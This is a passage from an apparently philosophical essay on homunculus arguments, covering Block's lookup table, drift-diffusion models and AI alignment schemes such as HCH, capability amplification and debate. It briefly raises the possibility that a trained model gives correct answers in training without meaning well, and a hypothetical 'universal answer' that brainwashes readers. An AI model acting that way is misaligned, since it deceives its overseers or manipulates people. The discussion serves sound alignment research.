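However, Bennett and Hacker do allow scientists to introduce new concepts. They even accept that people could agree to call a brain conscious whenever it is in the state that goes with the person's being conscious, though they see no use for this. A new meaning therefore has to be clear and useful. In the adding machine, "the clerk checks whether the counter is at 0" ended up meaning that an OR gate combines the counter's digits. That meaning is clear, and it lets us predict when the machine will stop. Nobody has a comparable translation of "part of the brain sort of believes that a door is open". If neuroscientists found one, they could drop the word "believes", and the homunculus would be discharged. The objection therefore counts against theories whose simplest parts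 still believe and decide things, but Dennett also considers those theories unfinished.

Bennett and Hacker's objection also depends less on parts and wholes than its name suggests. They deny that a computer literally calculates, because calculating requires a grasp of concepts. A computer is not part of a person, so this denial relies on their premise about behaviour. *The Nonsense View*, a 2018 chapter on the dispute, argues that their criticism fails by its own standards and that neuroscientists who know about the criticism do not endorse it.

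### A conversation from a table

A machine made entirely of unintelligent parts may explain nothing about intelligence, even if it behaves intelligently. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives an example based on the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

Suppose the test lasts an hour, so that there are only finitely many conversations anyone could type. Block imagines a large team of programmers who write down every conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep the character consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The judge replies, and the machine finds the conversations that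 begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth.

This machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed. But it only finds matching sentences and copies out the next one, so Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that being able to answer sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its answers also matters.

Block was arguing against behaviourists, who define intelligence by what a system does or can do, but his machine is also a problem for homuncular functionalists. It meets the three conditions for discharging a homunculus, because matching and copying are different from conversation, much simpler, and need no intelligence. It would also pass Dennett's test, since the program would run. Yet someone who studied the machine would learn nothing about how people hold a conversation. Any clever pun it made would be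 one that a programmer had thought of and put in the table. The intelligence has been relocated to the designers, and neither the three conditions nor a working program rules that out.

Block thinks that if designers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows belongs to the machine and not to them, just as a person's intelligence is their own however much their parents did to produce it. Arithmetic illustrates the difference between giving a machine a general method and giving it the answers. An engineer who wires up a machine to multiply by repeated addition never has to work out 27 times 4, whereas one who builds a machine that looks up products in a table has to supply 108 in advance, along with every other answer.

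Block adds in a note that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. He blames the extreme simplicity of its processing, not its having a designer. Taking away the designer does not improve the explanation, because then only luck accounts for the table's entries making sense.

The obvious reply is that no such table could exist. Block quotes an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

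(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also describes a more economical version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences can then vary, which reduces the total to 10⁷⁵⁰. Even if the judge had just ten possible remarks to choose from each time, there would be 10⁵⁰ conversations, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth.

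Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which has to hold in imaginary cases too. Dennett suggested redefining intelligence so that a system qualifies only if it answers sensibly while averting an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the work. Block replies that this gives up behaviourism, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition is either too weak or too strong. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until the conversation is over, some version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion completely, people might not qualify, since human minds may only postpone it too.

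The impossibility of the table is therefore a poor defence of a behaviourist definition, but it matters for understanding real systems. A system that can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge chooses must work out most of its answers from something vastly smaller than Block's table. Good performance on a wide enough range of questions is then strong evidence that the system has some way of generating answers, though it does not show how the system generates them.

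Stored answers can still account for part of a performance. Block describes a hybrid that combines a fairly small set of stored conversations with some tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines. If someone mentioned their father, that program could output a question about what else came to mind when they thought of him. SHRDLU was also a mixture of this kind, with its stored reply "Because you asked me to".

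### Whether Attneave and Dennett assume the regress away

Attneave and Dennett stop the regress of homunculi, or little men in the head, by giving each one less to do than the last. Nizami argues that this assumes the problem away. He says theorists brought in the homunculus because nerve impulses seemed meaningless unless something in the brain examined them, remembered them and made decisions about them. But anything that can do all that already has a mind, so by the same reasoning it needs an equally capable homunculus of its own. Nizami therefore thinks that a homunculus with fewer abilities is not a homunculus, and that Attneave and Dennett have changed the definition. He also asks what does the rest if Attneave's homunculus does not do everything.

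Nizami also denies that the stupidest homunculi are stupid enough. Dennett's simplest ones pick the larger of two numbers or answer yes or no, and Nizami says this is still making a decision, which is something whole people do. He quotes the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who argued that however simple and numerous a theorist makes the parts of a mind, their work will still involve purposes or information, and that nobody knows how to reduce these to processes that involve neither.

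Attneave and Dennett can reply that each homunculus has to be as capable as the last only if the first one does the whole job. They deny that it does, because other parts do the rest. Nizami is right about the little man who watches the picture, because that man does all the seeing. But the clerk who could add could not multiply, and the clerk who used the digit table did not need to know how to add. Nizami's point about yes and no also conflicts with his view, shared by Bennett and Hacker, that words such as "discriminating" and "interpreting" describe whole people and not neurons. If "deciding" is also such a word, then an open or closed switch decides nothing, and there is no decision to explain.

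Still, Attneave and Dennett have shown only that such a regress can end, not that it does end for every mental ability. Attneave wrote that for any behaviour there must be at least one neuron that "decides" whether to start it. Unless someone explains how that neuron decides, it is an undischarged homunculus. Margolis asked Dennett to analyse people's conscious and cognitive abilities into those of simpler parts "without remainder". Until someone does this for an ability such as understanding a sentence, Nizami has a point, because Dennett expects the regress to end but has not demonstrated that it does.

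Nizami proposes that abilities such as interpreting and comparing emerge from the activity of enormous numbers of neurons. This gets rid of the homunculi, but Dennett also believes that neurons together do what none of them can do alone. Unlike Nizami, he expects someone to explain how. Nizami suggests that truly emergent phenomena may be impossible to understand. If so, calling the mind emergent does not explain it either.

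### Small cakes

Scientists can also supply the missing intelligence themselves without noticing. *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, by the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, takes its title from the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake cannot list a cake as an ingredient, not even a small one. Likewise, a theory of thinking cannot include a part that already thinks.

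Their main example is the cognitive map, an inner map that rats and people are said to navigate by. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains neurons called place cells. A place cell fires when a rat enters a particular part of an enclosure from any direction, with the lights on or off. Many researchers describe these cells as building blocks of a map, and use the map to explain how the rat navigates.

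Guest and Martin object that a map is useful only to someone who can read it. The experimenters choose certain features of the maze, record the rat's brain activity and look for a match between the two. A match lets them work out from the recordings where the rat is, but it does not show what in the rat's brain reads the map, or how the brain made it. A theory that leaves this out relies on the researchers' own ability to read maps. The temperature and dampness of a brick in an outside wall also match the weather, but few people would conclude that the brick represents the weather. Bennett and Hacker had similarly argued that discovering a mapping in the brain is not the same as discovering a map.

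The best reply is that a machine can read a map. A satellite navigation device stores a list of junctions and the distances between them, and its program finds the shortest route by extending paths outwards from the starting point until one reaches the destination. The device contains no little man, so a theory that includes a map does not have to lead to a regress. But the theory must describe the procedure that uses the map. Guest and Martin quote Russell Epstein and colleagues, who say that a useful cognitive map requires a way of connecting it to fixed features of the surroundings and a way of planning a route, and they hold that nobody has found these mechanisms yet. Guest and Martin's argument therefore works against the current theory, but a more complete theory could answer it.

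Guest and Martin make the same criticism of computer models, including AI models. People label the training data, and their judgements of a model's outputs help to train it in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Guest and Martin think that scientists then present the result as the machine's work, when it is "human cognition masquerading as a formal model". So they reject Dennett's claim that a working program has no homunculi left in it. Buying a cake from a confectioner doesn't teach someone how to make one. Block's table likewise doesn't show how to produce its replies, because the programmers wrote them all.

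Guest and Martin also warn about models that are mathematically precise but could never work at full size. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij showed that some models of things people do effortlessly require intractable computations, which take so long on large problems that no brain could finish them. Guest and Martin call this van Rooij's regress and consider it a formal version of Ryle's. Such a model may run on a computer and give good results, but only because its makers are doing some of the work it is supposed to explain.

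Humans who help train a system are not always doing its work afterwards. People, too, learn many of their abilities from teachers. Block's distinction depends on whether someone worked out the particular answer in advance. A network trained on labelled photographs of dogs can recognise a dog in a photograph that nobody has labelled, so the people who wrote the labels did not supply that answer. But they did supply the categories, and the network's success does not explain how it tells dogs from other animals. The criticism is therefore stronger as a warning about what such models explain than as a claim that the ability belongs only to the humans.

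Guest and Martin do not want researchers to abandon the cognitive map. They want them to separate the thing they are explaining from the thing that does the explaining, and to say what they mean by the term:

- It may describe an observation, namely that the animal looks as if it is reading a map. This commits researchers to very little, since the Sun also looks as if it goes round the Earth.
- If it is the name of an ability, researchers have to say how that ability differs from others that already have names, such as navigation.
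- If it is the job of a brain region, they have to say whether only that region does it.
- If it is a type of mental representation, they have to say why the representation is like a map and not, for example, like a sentence.
- If it is a theory of how animals navigate, it has to specify the brain's internal states and what the brain does with them, without falling into either Ryle's regress or van Rooij's.

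They also advise researchers to start from a theory rather than from a match between brain activity and the task, because many different mechanisms could produce the same match. By this standard, the adding machine's wiring diagram is a theory of how it adds, but the firing of place cells is an observation that still needs a theory to explain it.

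## The case that the parts need not be simpler at all

Dennett and many of his critics agree that a theory of thinking must not include a part that already thinks. Other sciences do not seem to follow such a rule. The philosopher Elliott Sober concluded in 1982 that psychologists need the rule for some explanations but not others, and Carrie Figdor argued in 2018 that they can do without it.

### Why she saw the page, and what seeing is

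Philosophers often compare the little man in the head to Molière's joke that a potion sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The phrase only means a power to send people to sleep, so it explains nothing. Sober doubts that clever homunculi are empty in the same way. He credits Richard Rorty with noticing in 1979 that explanations of the same form are harmless in other sciences. An astronomer could explain how the planets revolve by saying that they consist of atoms whose own parts revolve in the same way. A biologist could explain how an animal digests its food by finding a parasite inside it that can do the same. Sober doubts that psychologists alone should have to avoid such explanations.

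The planets are a poor example, because a planet would keep orbiting the Sun whatever the particles in its atoms were doing. The parasite is a better one, and there are real cases like it, such as the gut microbes that many termites depend on to digest wood.

Sober considers two ways an explanation can be empty. It can cite something as its own cause, in which case it cannot be true. If an organism's "fitness" just means how many offspring it actually has, its fitness can't cause it to have them. An explanation can also be true but almost uninformative, like the claim that the potion puts people to sleep because it has some property that does so. The theory that clever homunculi produce our behavior is not empty in either way. It is false, but it makes many startling claims. If surgeons opened someone's skull and found a panel of intelligent little men connected to the eyes and limbs, they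 would learn a lot about how that person avoids walls and keeps up a witty conversation.

Sober thinks the fault depends on what someone wants explained. Suppose someone asks why a particular woman just saw the page in front of her. "A little man in her head looked at the image on her retina" would be a good answer if it were true, since she would have missed the page had he been asleep. The same answer is useless if the question is what seeing is, because the little man sees too, and the theorist now has two cases of seeing to explain. Similarly, the parasite can explain how an animal digested its lunch, but anyone who wants to know what digestion is must now ask what the animal and the parasite have in common. Philosophers call the particular event a token and the kind of event a type. Sober concludes that homunculi have to be stupid only in explanations of types.

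Sober's examples also suggest a way to explain a kind without simpler parts. To understand what revolving is, he looks to the laws of motion, which cover both planets and atoms, rather than to parts that revolve a little less. For digestion, he wants laws about how organisms get energy from their surroundings. Cummins had likewise distinguished explaining something by a general law from breaking an ability down into simpler ones. If a law can explain a kind of ability, stupid homunculi may be unnecessary even to explain the kind.

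### Abilities that recur in the parts

Figdor makes this argument for the mind. She points out that scientists often find the same ability in a thing and in its parts, and that nobody objects. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. A machine lifts boxes because its engine has a camshaft that lifts valve covers. Perhaps no one could build a dog out of tiny dogs, she says, but that limit applies to objects and not to what they do.

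Her examples vary in strength. In one, a monkey swings through the trees by grabbing and releasing vines while neurons in its brain release glutamate, a signalling chemical. These two processes have little in common beyond the word "release". The piano string is a more convincing example because physicists use one model, the harmonic oscillator, for vibrations at many scales.

Psychologists also use some models at more than one scale. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed the temporal difference model, in which an animal learns by predicting what will come next. They based it on data from animals, including people, but suggested that it might also fit groups of neurons. Twenty years later, Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used it to simulate real patterns of activity in neurons. The same model can thus describe prediction in a dog and in some of its brain cells.

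Figdor credits the philosopher Joseph Margolis with an earlier objection to the demand for stupider parts. Sigmund Freud explained behaviour, some of it quite simple, by a complex unconscious mind, and the many people who rejected his theory did not do so because the unconscious was too clever. Margolis (1980) also argued, in *The Trouble with Homunculus Theories*, that the relation between a person and their parts in psychology is fundamentally different from the relation between large objects and their particles in physics. But Figdor's comparisons with strings and planets assume that the two relations are alike.

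A defender of simpler parts can answer that minds are a special case. Scientists know in principle how to explain a vibrating molecule, but the mind is mysterious, so finding the same ability in its parts only spreads the mystery. Figdor replies that this concedes her point, because it blames the mystery and not the repetition. If people understood deciding as well as they understand rotating, they could find it in a neuron without any loss. She suggests that two conditions together keep rotation from being mysterious:

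- **Familiarity:** people already have some idea of what rotating is, from spinning tops, ballerinas and drills.
- **Objective constraints:** the equations of angular momentum determine whether something is rotating, however little it resembles a top.

Decisions are familiar to everyone. Figdor thinks mathematical models have begun to supply the objective constraints, and her main example is the drift-diffusion model.

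### The drift-diffusion model

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed the model in 1978 for quick choices between two options. In a typical experiment, a student looks at a blurred picture and presses one key for a house or another for a face. According to the model, the student adds up evidence over time and responds when the total reaches a threshold for one of the answers. The drift is the average speed at which the total moves towards an answer, and the diffusion is the random variation in that movement.

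In a simplified version, suppose the picture is of a house, and each glimpse adds 1 to the total if it looks like a house and subtracts 1 if it looks like a face. The picture is so blurred that only 60% of glimpses look like a house. A student who answers after one glimpse will be right 60% of the time. A cautious student, who waits until the total reaches 3 or −3, will be right 77% of the time but will need about eight glimpses on average. If the experimenter sharpens the picture so that 80% of glimpses look like a house, the cautious student will be right 98% of the time and will need only about five glimpses on average.

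People behave in much the same way. They are slower and less accurate when the picture is less clear, and they make more mistakes when someone tells them to hurry.

In the full model, evidence arrives continuously. If v is the drift, σ² measures the noise, and B is the distance from the starting point to either threshold, then

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vB/σ²))

A clearer picture increases v and a more cautious student has a larger B, so both make a correct answer more likely. The equation has no term specific to students or brains, so researchers can test it on any creature that picks one of two options, and they can't choose in advance where it will fit.

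Shamik DasGupta and colleagues tested the model in 2014 on fruit flies that had to tell two concentrations of the same odour apart. When the concentrations were closer together, the flies took longer and made more mistakes, as the model predicts. Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene were even slower at the difficult choices. Figdor thinks that a fit like this between model and behaviour can justify saying that an animal accumulates evidence and decides, even if the animal looks nothing like a person, and that the same reasoning could apply to part of a brain.

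### Where an ability occurs and how it works

The defender of simpler parts can reply that a shared equation shows where an ability occurs but not how anything achieves it. Brown, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* that many different neural circuits are equivalent to the drift-diffusion model. They studied mice running through a virtual maze with towers on both sides, where the reward was on the side with more towers. They designed two circuits that could keep the count. In one, two chains of neurons compete, and the difference in their activity represents the count. In the other, a bump of activity moves through the network, and its position represents the count. In recordings of 14,247 neurons, the neocortex mostly matched the competing chains and the hippocampus the moving bump, so the two regions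 may do the same job in different ways.

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, doubts that a shared equation can even show which systems have an ability. Equations for flowing liquids also predict traffic, because density and speed are related in the same way in both, but traffic is not a liquid. Psychologists built the drift-diffusion model on the assumption that people make decisions, so its success with people is not what shows that they do, and Drayson sees no reason why its success with flies should show that flies do. Other models of human decisions include steps such as identifying a goal and recalling the options, and nobody has successfully applied those models to flies. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, similarly argues that the drift-diffusion model can reveal the processes behind something's decisions only if we already accept that it makes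 decisions.

By Drayson's account, Figdor accepts that scientists could have good reasons to deny that a body of water makes decisions even if the drift-diffusion model fitted it. But then fitting the model is weaker evidence of deciding than fitting the equations of angular momentum is of rotating. Those equations describe the rotation itself, whereas the model describes a pattern of choices and response times from which scientists infer a decision. Figdor acknowledges this and replies that people also judge one another's minds by inference from behaviour. That is a fair reply about what counts as evidence, but the model's fit is still one piece of evidence among several.

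Figdor has a better answer to the complaint that equations leave out how an ability works. She asks what would be missing if scientists could also describe the mechanism behind an ability at every level where it occurs. Until they had done so, the explanation would be incomplete but not circular.

In the fruit fly, researchers have already found much of the mechanism. Groschner, Chan Wah Hak and colleagues studied about 160 of the fly's 100,000 neurons in *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (2018). Each signal to one of these cells slightly raises its membrane voltage, and the cell fires when the voltage is high enough. From rest, this takes about six or seven signals at once. The voltage works as the running total, and the firing point as the threshold. Potassium channels called Shal lower the voltage again. The FoxP gene limits the number of these channels,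 and in the mutant flies the current through them nearly doubles.

The model explains how this affects the mutants' choices. The extra channels reduce the drift v to about 0.53 of normal, but they also smooth out random jitter, so the noise σ² falls to about 0.52 of normal. The ratio v/σ² hardly changes, so with the same threshold the formula gives the same accuracy. But at a given accuracy and threshold, the average decision time is inversely proportional to the drift, so the mutants should take nearly twice as long to decide. The mutants were in fact slower and no less accurate, and their reaction times returned to normal when the researchers interfered with the Shal channels in these cells. The match is between averages, not individual decisions, and Groschner and colleagues note that other cells may accumulate evidence too.

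Figdor is right that finding the same ability in a part can be informative. The drift-diffusion model fits both the fly and a type of cell inside it, and the cell helps to explain the fly's speed. In *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, DePasquale, Brody and colleagues (2024) studied rats that heard clicks on the left and right and had to turn towards the side with more. They fitted the same family of models to the rats' choices and to activity in three brain regions. The fitted models differed between regions, and none matched the model of the whole animal. One region gave extra weight to early clicks, and another weighted all clicks almost evenly. A region that favours early evidence and one that favours late evidence could together produce a balanced choice. A region's activity may only reflect a total kept elsewhere, but if the regions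 do accumulate evidence, the rat's ability would come partly from parts with the same kind of ability. It is therefore too strict to require every part to have an ability that is different from the whole's and simpler.

The requirement that the explanation end in parts without intelligence is harder to give up. In the fly, the explanation of how the cell accumulates evidence ends with channels and electric charges, which do not weigh evidence. More generally, if a brain has finitely many levels, there is a lowest level at which mental abilities occur, and the parts below it have none. A mechanism for an ability at that level therefore cannot rely on mental abilities in its parts. Filling in mechanisms level by level leads to the mindless parts that homuncular functionalists wanted, even if the parts do not get steadily stupider on the way down. The exception would be a mental ability as basic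 as electric charge, with laws but no mechanism, and Figdor does not argue for one.

In a review of Figdor's book *Pieces of Mind*, Smortchkova compares rotation with colour. Physicists can explain rotation by laws that apply at every level, but they explain an object's colour by how it reflects light, without appealing to further colours. Smortchkova thinks researchers should find out case by case which mental abilities need the kind of explanation colour gets. For the fly's choice between odours, the equation shows what the cells and the fly have in common, but researchers had to look at the channels to explain why the mutants are slow.

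### A tree whose nodes are people

Applying Sober's distinction to task trees is my own idea; he was not writing about them. Suppose a head teacher wants to know how much paint the school's classrooms need. She asks one colleague how many classrooms there are, another to measure the walls of a typical one, and a third how far a litre of paint goes. They answer 20 classrooms, 90 square metres and 10 square metres per litre, and she works out that the school needs 180 litres.

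The tree fully explains why the answer was 180. It shows who answered which question, what they said and how the head teacher combined the figures. It also shows that a measurement of 80 square metres would have led to 160 litres instead. Her colleagues are as clever as she is, but this does not undermine the explanation, just as the parasite's ability to digest does not undermine the explanation of the animal's lunch.

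The same tree does not explain how people understand a question, or how the colleague with the tape measure knew to leave out the windows. Everyone in the tree could do such things before the head teacher asked. If that colleague asked two others to measure a wall each, there would be two more people whose competence needed explaining. HCH is an extreme case because every node is a copy of the same person. A record of its calls could fully explain how it reached a particular answer, but not how that person came to be competent.

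Figdor's approach would require a model that fits both a person answering alone and a tree of people answering together. The drift-diffusion model does not do this for open questions, because it covers choices between two options. Even a model that did would leave the mechanism inside each person unspecified. But if the head teacher doubts the 180 litres, she only needs to know where the three figures came from, and she can ask her colleagues.

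## The case that weak agents can be combined into a strong and trustworthy one

The head teacher could have counted the classrooms and measured the walls herself, so her tree only saved her time. Christiano wanted to know whether a tree can answer questions that nobody in it could answer alone, and how far the answers can improve if people use them to train better helpers and build the next tree from those helpers. In 2016 he set out a general theory of this problem, which he called capability amplification.

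### A chain of better policies

A policy is a rule for how an agent responds to any input. If A is a policy, the amplified policy A⁺ is whatever a person can do within a time limit by running as many copies of A as they like, along with any other tools they have. Christiano suggests a limit of one day for a policy that takes one second, so A⁺ may need far more resources to run than A. A⁺ only has to be better than A, meaning that people would be happier with what it does in the situations they expect to meet. He writes A⁺ ⪰ C when people would be at least as happy with A⁺ as with another policy C.

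Distillation then has to produce a fast policy that captures some of the improvement, so Christiano fixes a class of policies that are cheap to run, such as everything a neural network with ten layers can do. A policy C in this class is reachable from A if there is a chain of cheap policies

A = B₀, B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ = C, with Bᵢ⁺ ⪰ Bᵢ₊₁ at every step.

Each policy in the chain is no better than the amplified version of the one before it. The goal is to reach every policy in the class by such a chain, starting from ∅, the policy that does nothing.

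Suppose the task is to add up a long list of numbers, and a person only has time to cut a list in half and add two numbers. In the first round, the person works alone and can add up a list of two. A fast model then learns to do the same. With that model, the person can manage a list of four by cutting it in half, getting each half's total from the model and adding the two totals. A new model trained on those answers can also manage four, so with its help the person can manage eight. The length doubles each round and reaches 1,048,576 numbers in the twentieth, although the person never adds more than two numbers at a time.

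The chain might stop early because no network in the class is big enough to add more than, say, a thousand numbers. It might also meet an obstruction, which Christiano defines as a division of the class into a low part and a high part such that amplifying a policy from the low part never produces anything as good as a policy in the high part. Suppose the person could only cut lists in half and copy numbers. The low part could then contain every policy that only ever returns a number already on the list. A person working with such answers can only copy another number from the list, so no amount of amplification will produce a policy that adds.

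If amplification cannot reach some policy, there is an obstruction whose low part contains the starting policy and every policy reachable from it, and whose high part contains the rest. Christiano hoped researchers would develop amplification methods and look for obstructions until they had a method and an obstruction that together showed exactly how far the method could go.

A chain may exist without anyone knowing how to find it. A policy's value in the chain depends on how much it helps the person, and a policy with worse answers might help more than one with better answers. The best model to train next is therefore not always the one that performs best on its own.

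Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give reasons to expect that each step is easier than organising a team of people. The copies of the agent don't have to work together efficiently, because even if ten of them do only 10% better than one, the result is still worth training on. They can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be one that can be done in parallel. They also have no careers or rivalries to manage. If ability could be measured on a single scale and every round added 10%, 25 rounds would multiply it by almost eleven. But the argument doesn't guarantee that the next round will also add 10%, and a round that met an obstruction would add nothing that mattered.

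### A computation made of people

Christiano uses H for everything the human side contributes, which is the person's own responses and all their tools other than A. Amplification is then a simple procedure that calls on H and on A. He shows by induction that A always drops out:

1. The policy ∅ does nothing, so ∅⁺ is a procedure that calls only on H.
2. The policy ∅⁺⁺ calls on H and on ∅⁺. Replace each call to ∅⁺ with the procedure from step 1, and only calls to H remain.
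3. If the policy after n rounds calls only on H, then the policy after n + 1 rounds calls on H and on that policy, and the same replacement again leaves only H.

After any number of rounds, the result is a computation made only of calls to H. Its description stays short because it is one procedure nested inside itself, but the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Adding two numbers in the first round takes one call, adding four in the second takes three, adding eight in the third takes seven, and the twentieth round takes 1,048,575.

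Under some technical assumptions, the sequence ∅⁺, ∅⁺⁺, ∅⁺⁺⁺, … converges to a limit, Ω, which Christiano describes as very similar to HCH. Ω is a fixed point, so amplifying it changes nothing. It is impossible to run but has a short definition in terms of H. Christiano argues that whatever Ω cannot do is unreachable. Researchers can therefore look for obstructions without thinking about neural networks, by asking what an unlimited number of people could do together if each had limited time.

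The induction assumes that each new model does exactly what the amplified system did, whereas a trained model only approximates it. A fixed point can also be bad. In a comment on Christiano's 2018 post *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy gives that answer, the definition of HCH is satisfied. Christiano agreed that the definition can have bad solutions and said someone would have to rule them out. A tower of finite height avoids the problem, because the people in its bottom row answer without help. It is less clear where a single model will end up after repeated training on trees built from its own answers.

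### The part that nobody discharges

In HCH, the questions get easier on the way down, but every node has the same abilities. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of a person who has to work out 351 × 5,019 and asks a copy of themselves for 300 × 5,019. The clerks in the earlier multiplication example, by contrast, could each do less than the one before.

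Christiano also designed a version called meta-execution, in which another tree of people makes each decision H would have made. Ought points out that this version "still bottoms out at H", so by Dennett's standards H remains an undischarged homunculus.

Defenders accept this because they want to extend human judgement rather than explain it. Christiano considers HCH the best way to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he says it has plenty of problems. Richard Kennaway objected in a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH* that it would only give the answer the person would have reached unaided, but faster. A defender can happily agree if "unaided" allows the person millions of years to think.

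Replacing H with parts that have no intelligence would defeat the purpose. Christiano and colleagues describe how a tree might compare two designs for a public transport system. It divides the question into usefulness, cost and risk, then divides cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, and so on. Eventually someone has to weigh shorter journeys against years of building work, and no measurement does this for them. The system's goal is implicit in how the person chooses subquestions and combines the answers, and isn't stated separately. The model is supposed to learn the goal from those choices while it learns to do the task well.

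Here, "trustworthy" means only that a system is aligned, which Christiano defined in a 2021 interview with AXRP host Filan as trying to do what people want. An aligned system can still make mistakes. The argument for trusting an amplified system has the same form as the induction. If a person and their helpers all mean well, the group means well, and a model that imitates the group learns to mean well too. But well-meant answers could combine into something nobody intended, and a model could learn to give the right answers in training for reasons other than meaning well.

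Small errors in a system's picture of human preferences may not matter much. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* says that a system whose picture is roughly right will still ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them. People could then correct the remaining errors. This is plausible if the picture can be quite wrong and the system still behaves this way, but nobody has measured how wrong it can be.

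Christiano also thinks that the more guarded the person in HCH is, the more likely the system is to reflect their interests, but the less it can do. Someone who ignores every argument they cannot follow is hard to mislead, but gets little benefit from a helper who knows more than they do.

### A million trivial nodes

The most exact argument that weak nodes can form a strong tree comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems take to solve. The argument uses statements such as "there is an x such that for every y, x and y are different", where x and y can each be 0 or 1.

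To test this statement, the top node asks about x = 0 and x = 1 separately and answers yes if either reply is yes. Each of the two nodes below it must check every y, so it asks about y = 0 and y = 1 and answers yes only if both replies are yes. The check fails at y = 0 when x is 0 and at y = 1 when x is 1, so both nodes answer no and the statement is false. If the order is reversed, so that for every y there is an x that differs from it, the statement is true because x can depend on y.

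Now suppose there are 20 variables, with "there is" and "for every" taking turns, followed by a longer formula. The tree splits in two 20 times, so it has

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

leaves, which are the nodes at the bottom. A leaf has a value for every variable and only has to check whether the formula comes out true. Each of the 1,048,575 nodes above the leaves only has to combine two answers. Nobody in the tree does anything difficult or sees the whole problem, yet the tree settles a question that hardly anyone could settle by looking at the formula.

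One person who played every node in turn, at a second each, would finish in about 24 days. They would need very little paper, because they would only have to track one path down the tree at a time. Problems that can be solved in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, form a class called PSPACE. A polynomial amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Any problem in PSPACE can be turned into an alternating statement like these.

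*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses this fact to prove that, for every problem in PSPACE, a debate with polynomially many moves and a suitable polynomial-time judge gives the right answer if both sides play perfectly. In the example, Alice argues that the statement is true and chooses the values for "there is", while Bob argues that it is false and chooses the values for "for every". Whoever is right can win whatever the other does. After 20 moves, the judge checks the formula for the chosen values, which is one leaf out of more than a million.

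A longer debate lets the same judge answer harder questions. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer only the problems in the class P. If a model proposes an answer and the judge checks it, together they can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Letting an opponent reply extends the range further, and so does each extra turn. When the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, they can handle all the problems in PSPACE.

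Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six. She has to say how many are in each half, and answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure. She divides that half again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes her count for 12 to 15. After two more rounds, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that her figures add up and that 15 is 3 times 5. For numbers below 1,048,576, the same procedure would take 20 halvings.

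The theorem is about debate, but Irving and colleagues extend the idea to amplification. PSPACE can be defined by games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or equivalently by recursion to polynomial depth, which corresponds to a task tree. Irving and colleagues therefore expect the two methods to have similar capabilities, at least in theory.

In practice, nobody could run most of these trees. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, or about 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. Distillation is therefore necessary. If a fast model can handle 99 variables, a person can handle 100 by asking it two questions. The model then has to learn to handle 100 itself, and most complexity theorists believe that no fast method can do this for every formula. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect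 trainable models to cover all of PSPACE. They conclude that, in theory, the limit can come from the models and how well people can train them, rather than from the weakness of the judge.

Perfect play raises a similar difficulty, because Bob may have to solve most of the problem himself to choose a winning value. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) deals with this by also limiting the time that the honest debater needs. When a debate protocol with this limit exists for a problem, a debater who argues for the correct answer within the limit can expect to do better than one who argues against it.

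The alternating statement is also a special case because each variable fixes how to divide the question and how to combine the answers, so the homunculi can be very simple. An OR gate could replace every "there is" node, an AND gate could replace every "for every" node, and a small circuit could check the formula at each leaf. A question about two transport systems doesn't come with these instructions, so the person has to work them out, which is one of the things H is for. The theorem therefore shows that trivial nodes are enough when a question comes with its own division, but it gives no evidence that people can find a good division for questions that don't.

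Irving and colleagues have related doubts about debate. A debate follows a single line of argument, which works well if the judge can combine different lines of evidence by something as simple as addition, but may not work otherwise. A good argument may also depend on concepts the judge lacks, or on a way of reasoning that no human yet understands.

### What a tree of people may be unable to reach

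Christiano described two problems for his own proposal. In one, he supposes that his brain contains a secret random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every sequence of bits. The only way to learn the value of f for a sequence is to read him the sequence at one bit per second, after which he will tell you the value.

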